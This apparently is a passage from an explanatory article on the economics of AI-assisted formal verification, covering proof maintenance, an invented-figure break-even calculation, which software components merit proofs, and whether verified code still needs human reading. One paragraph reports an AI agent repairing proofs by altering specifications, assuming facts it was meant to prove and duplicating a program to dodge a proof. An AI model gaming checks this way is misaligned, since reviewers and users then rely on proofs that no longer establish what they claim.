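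Proof doesn't always slow a program down. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) found it gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky, according to astrangeattractor. The shop could start with a plain program, measure it, and speed up only the parts where customers would notice the difference. An extra millisecond spent searching approvals hardly matters in a refund service that waits for a bank's reply.

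### Keeping old proofs working

A finished proof needs maintenance even if the code doesn't change. An agent spent about an hour repairing the old SPARK proof, which no longer worked with the latest prover. Ochem then asked the agent to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the time limit for each condition from 600 seconds to 120. Running the prover took up most of the session, and Ochem argues that this is much cheaper than running a large AI model.

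The repair went well partly because the old code contained many notes explaining why it was correct, and the prover identified exactly which steps had failed. Spiwack, who was more sceptical of the approach, also found agents good at updating proofs after the code changes.

An agent may repair a proof by changing what it proves. Spiwack's agent altered specifications, assumed facts it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Such changes are easy to miss among thousands of lines of updated proof. Spiwack recommends keeping important statements apart from long proofs, so that a reviewer notices any change to the statements. The shop could put the refund contract in a separate file.

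AI-written proofs can also contain unnecessary steps. Milnes wrote a tool that removes one step at a time and checks whether the proof still works. Removing one such step saved 104 seconds of processor time on every run.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund service has a 2% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw during the three years the shop expects to use it. The flaw would cost 5 million dollars. The expected loss is 2% of 5 million, or 100,000 dollars. A rule that removes 60% of that risk is therefore worth up to 60,000 dollars:

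```
value of a rule = chance of the flaw × loss × share of the risk removed
                = 0.02 × 5,000,000 × 0.60
                = 60,000
```

The shop has to compare that figure with the net cost over the same three years. Suppose a set of simplicity rules costs 20,000 dollars to introduce, 15,000 to maintain and 9,000 in lost sales from a feature the shop gives up, but saves 6,000 in review time. The net cost is 38,000 dollars, which is 22,000 less than the 60,000 the rules are worth, so the shop should keep them.

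The 2% chance of a flaw is uncertain, but the manager can calculate the chance at which the rules break even. At a cost of 38,000 dollars, that is 38,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.60), or about 1.3%. The manager may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 1.3% than to estimate it exactly. If it is above 1.3%, the rules save more than they cost.

Rules also overlap, so a rule is worth less once others are in place. After the first set has removed 60% of the risk, 40,000 dollars of expected loss remains. Another rule that halves the risk is then worth 20,000 dollars, although it would have been worth 50,000 on its own.

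If losing 5 million dollars would bankrupt the shop, it may reasonably pay more than the formula suggests, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Kleppmann points out that the harm from bugs often falls on users, so a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue users' safety and may be tempted to pay too little.

### When the writer may be searching for gaps

The 60% reduction assumes that flaws are accidental. In the earlier model, a searching writer still had a 92% chance of success under the rule. If the simplicity rules have the same weak effect here, and the 2% is now the chance that a searching writer is at work, the rules would remove 8% of the risk. They would then be worth $8,000, far less than they cost.

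The shop could instead pay 50,000 dollars for a contract and proof that no large refund goes out without a manager's approval. Suppose this would remove 65% of the accidental risk. A writer searching for ways to do harm would try another route, so the calculation has to include the most damaging route still open. If that route could cost the shop 1.75 million dollars instead of 5 million, the proof saves 2% of the 3.25 million difference, which is also 65,000 dollars.

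| Invented figures, in dollars | Simplicity rules | Proof of the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 38,000 | 50,000 |
| Net value if flaws are accidental | +22,000 | +15,000 |
| Net value if the writer is searching | −30,000 | +15,000 |

The simplicity rules are the better choice against accidents, while the proof is better against a searching writer. If both contribute to the risk, the simplicity rules are no longer worthwhile once searching writers account for more than about 42% of it.

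How much the proof saves depends on how damaging the next-worst route is. If the writer could also steal 5 million dollars by changing the bank details on approved refunds, proving only the approvals would save almost nothing. The shop would have to close both routes, which is easier if all payments pass through one small component.

### Which rules suit which components

The shop doesn't have to apply the same rules everywhere.

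| Component | Rules worth paying for | What people still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Memory-safe language and size limits on input, with a proof if the format has a published definition | How the program treats input that the definition leaves open |
| Access check | Full contract and proof, in a small component with few dependencies | Whether the policy gives the right people access |
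| Refund service | Proof of the rules about money, with size limits on the remaining code | The policy, and the connection to the bank |
| User interface | Strict types and size limits | How it looks and whether customers can use it |

A parser receives whatever an attacker chooses to send, so ruling out memory errors should come first. Whether to prove more than that depends on the format. Spiwack found no real specification for the SAT solver's parser, but Philipp's agents proved that their parsers for security certificates and web requests followed the formats' existing written rules. If a file format was developed in-house over several years, specifying it might take more work than replacing it with a standard one.

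An access check is the best candidate for a full proof. It takes a person, an action and a policy, and returns yes or no. The code is short, everything else relies on it, and an attacker has good reason to search it for gaps. De Moura notes that AWS has used Lean to verify Cedar, its engine for these decisions.

The refund service's rules about approval and double payment are short and worth proving, but the wording of a confirmation email isn't worth a proof. For rules between those extremes, the shop can write a contract and give it to an AI reviewer without proving the code. This approach did well in the Anthropic experiment that Help Net Security reported.

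Formal contracts help least with the user interface. Philipp's agents built a messaging program and proved that parts of its interface had no run-time errors, but no proof could show that it felt smooth or looked acceptable. The shop can still limit the damage from a badly written page by giving the interface no power to pay anyone. If every request has to go through the access check and the refund service, the page can confuse a customer but can't send out 9,000 dollars.

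For shared components such as encryption, compression and databases, the shop should look for verified versions before paying for its own proofs. De Moura would verify such components first because so much other software relies on them. But switching to a verified version may take a lot of work. miTLS, an older verified version of TLS, offered different functions from OpenSSL, so programmers would have had to rewrite their applications to use it. The garbage collector described by F* avoids this problem because it can directly replace the one in a particular version of the OCaml language.

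### Whether cheap proof can replace reading

Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream and hopes that people will then stop reading AI-written code. Programmers already ignore the machine code a compiler produces, and he thinks they could treat proved code the same way. De Moura argues that if AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software, a proof saves money by replacing months of testing with hours of checking. He offers no company's financial data to support this, and in Milnes's project verified code still took about twice the human time.

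However, Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. For a queue that several parts of a program share, for example, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether memory can run out and which steps must run without interruption. Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

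Kleppmann and de Moura agree that specification becomes the hard part. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone who has checked the specifications still needs to read the code. Milnes says no: "If they're right the code is right!" By Milnes's count, a reviewer could skip two-thirds of the verified project's lines, which leaves about 48,000 to read. Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026), the announcement of Milnes's talk, says review time is now the bottleneck.

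Spiwack says people still need to read the code, because even a full specification of a function's results doesn't describe how it reaches them. The 16 speed faults in Milnes's own code support this argument. But an AI found them by comparing the code with requirements already in the textbook, so they don't show that a person must read every line.

Kleppmann's comparison with compilers works better for widely used components, such as a compression library with a published format, than for the refund contract. Millions of programs rely on the same definition of a language, so somebody is likely to notice a mistake in it. The refund contract has only one user, so a mistake in it may stay hidden until it costs money.

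Losing touch with the code also makes it harder to supervise the agent. Spiwack ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines and couldn't tell whether the agent was stuck or just slow, or how to help it. Philipp argues that engineers remain responsible for AI-written code and must be able to read and explain it.

For the refund service, the shop could stop reading the proofs and implementation of any function whose contract fully determines its results and what it may change, as long as separate tests cover speed and memory. It should keep reading the connecting code, where no contract applies. At least one engineer should also know the verified part well enough to repair it when the agent can't.
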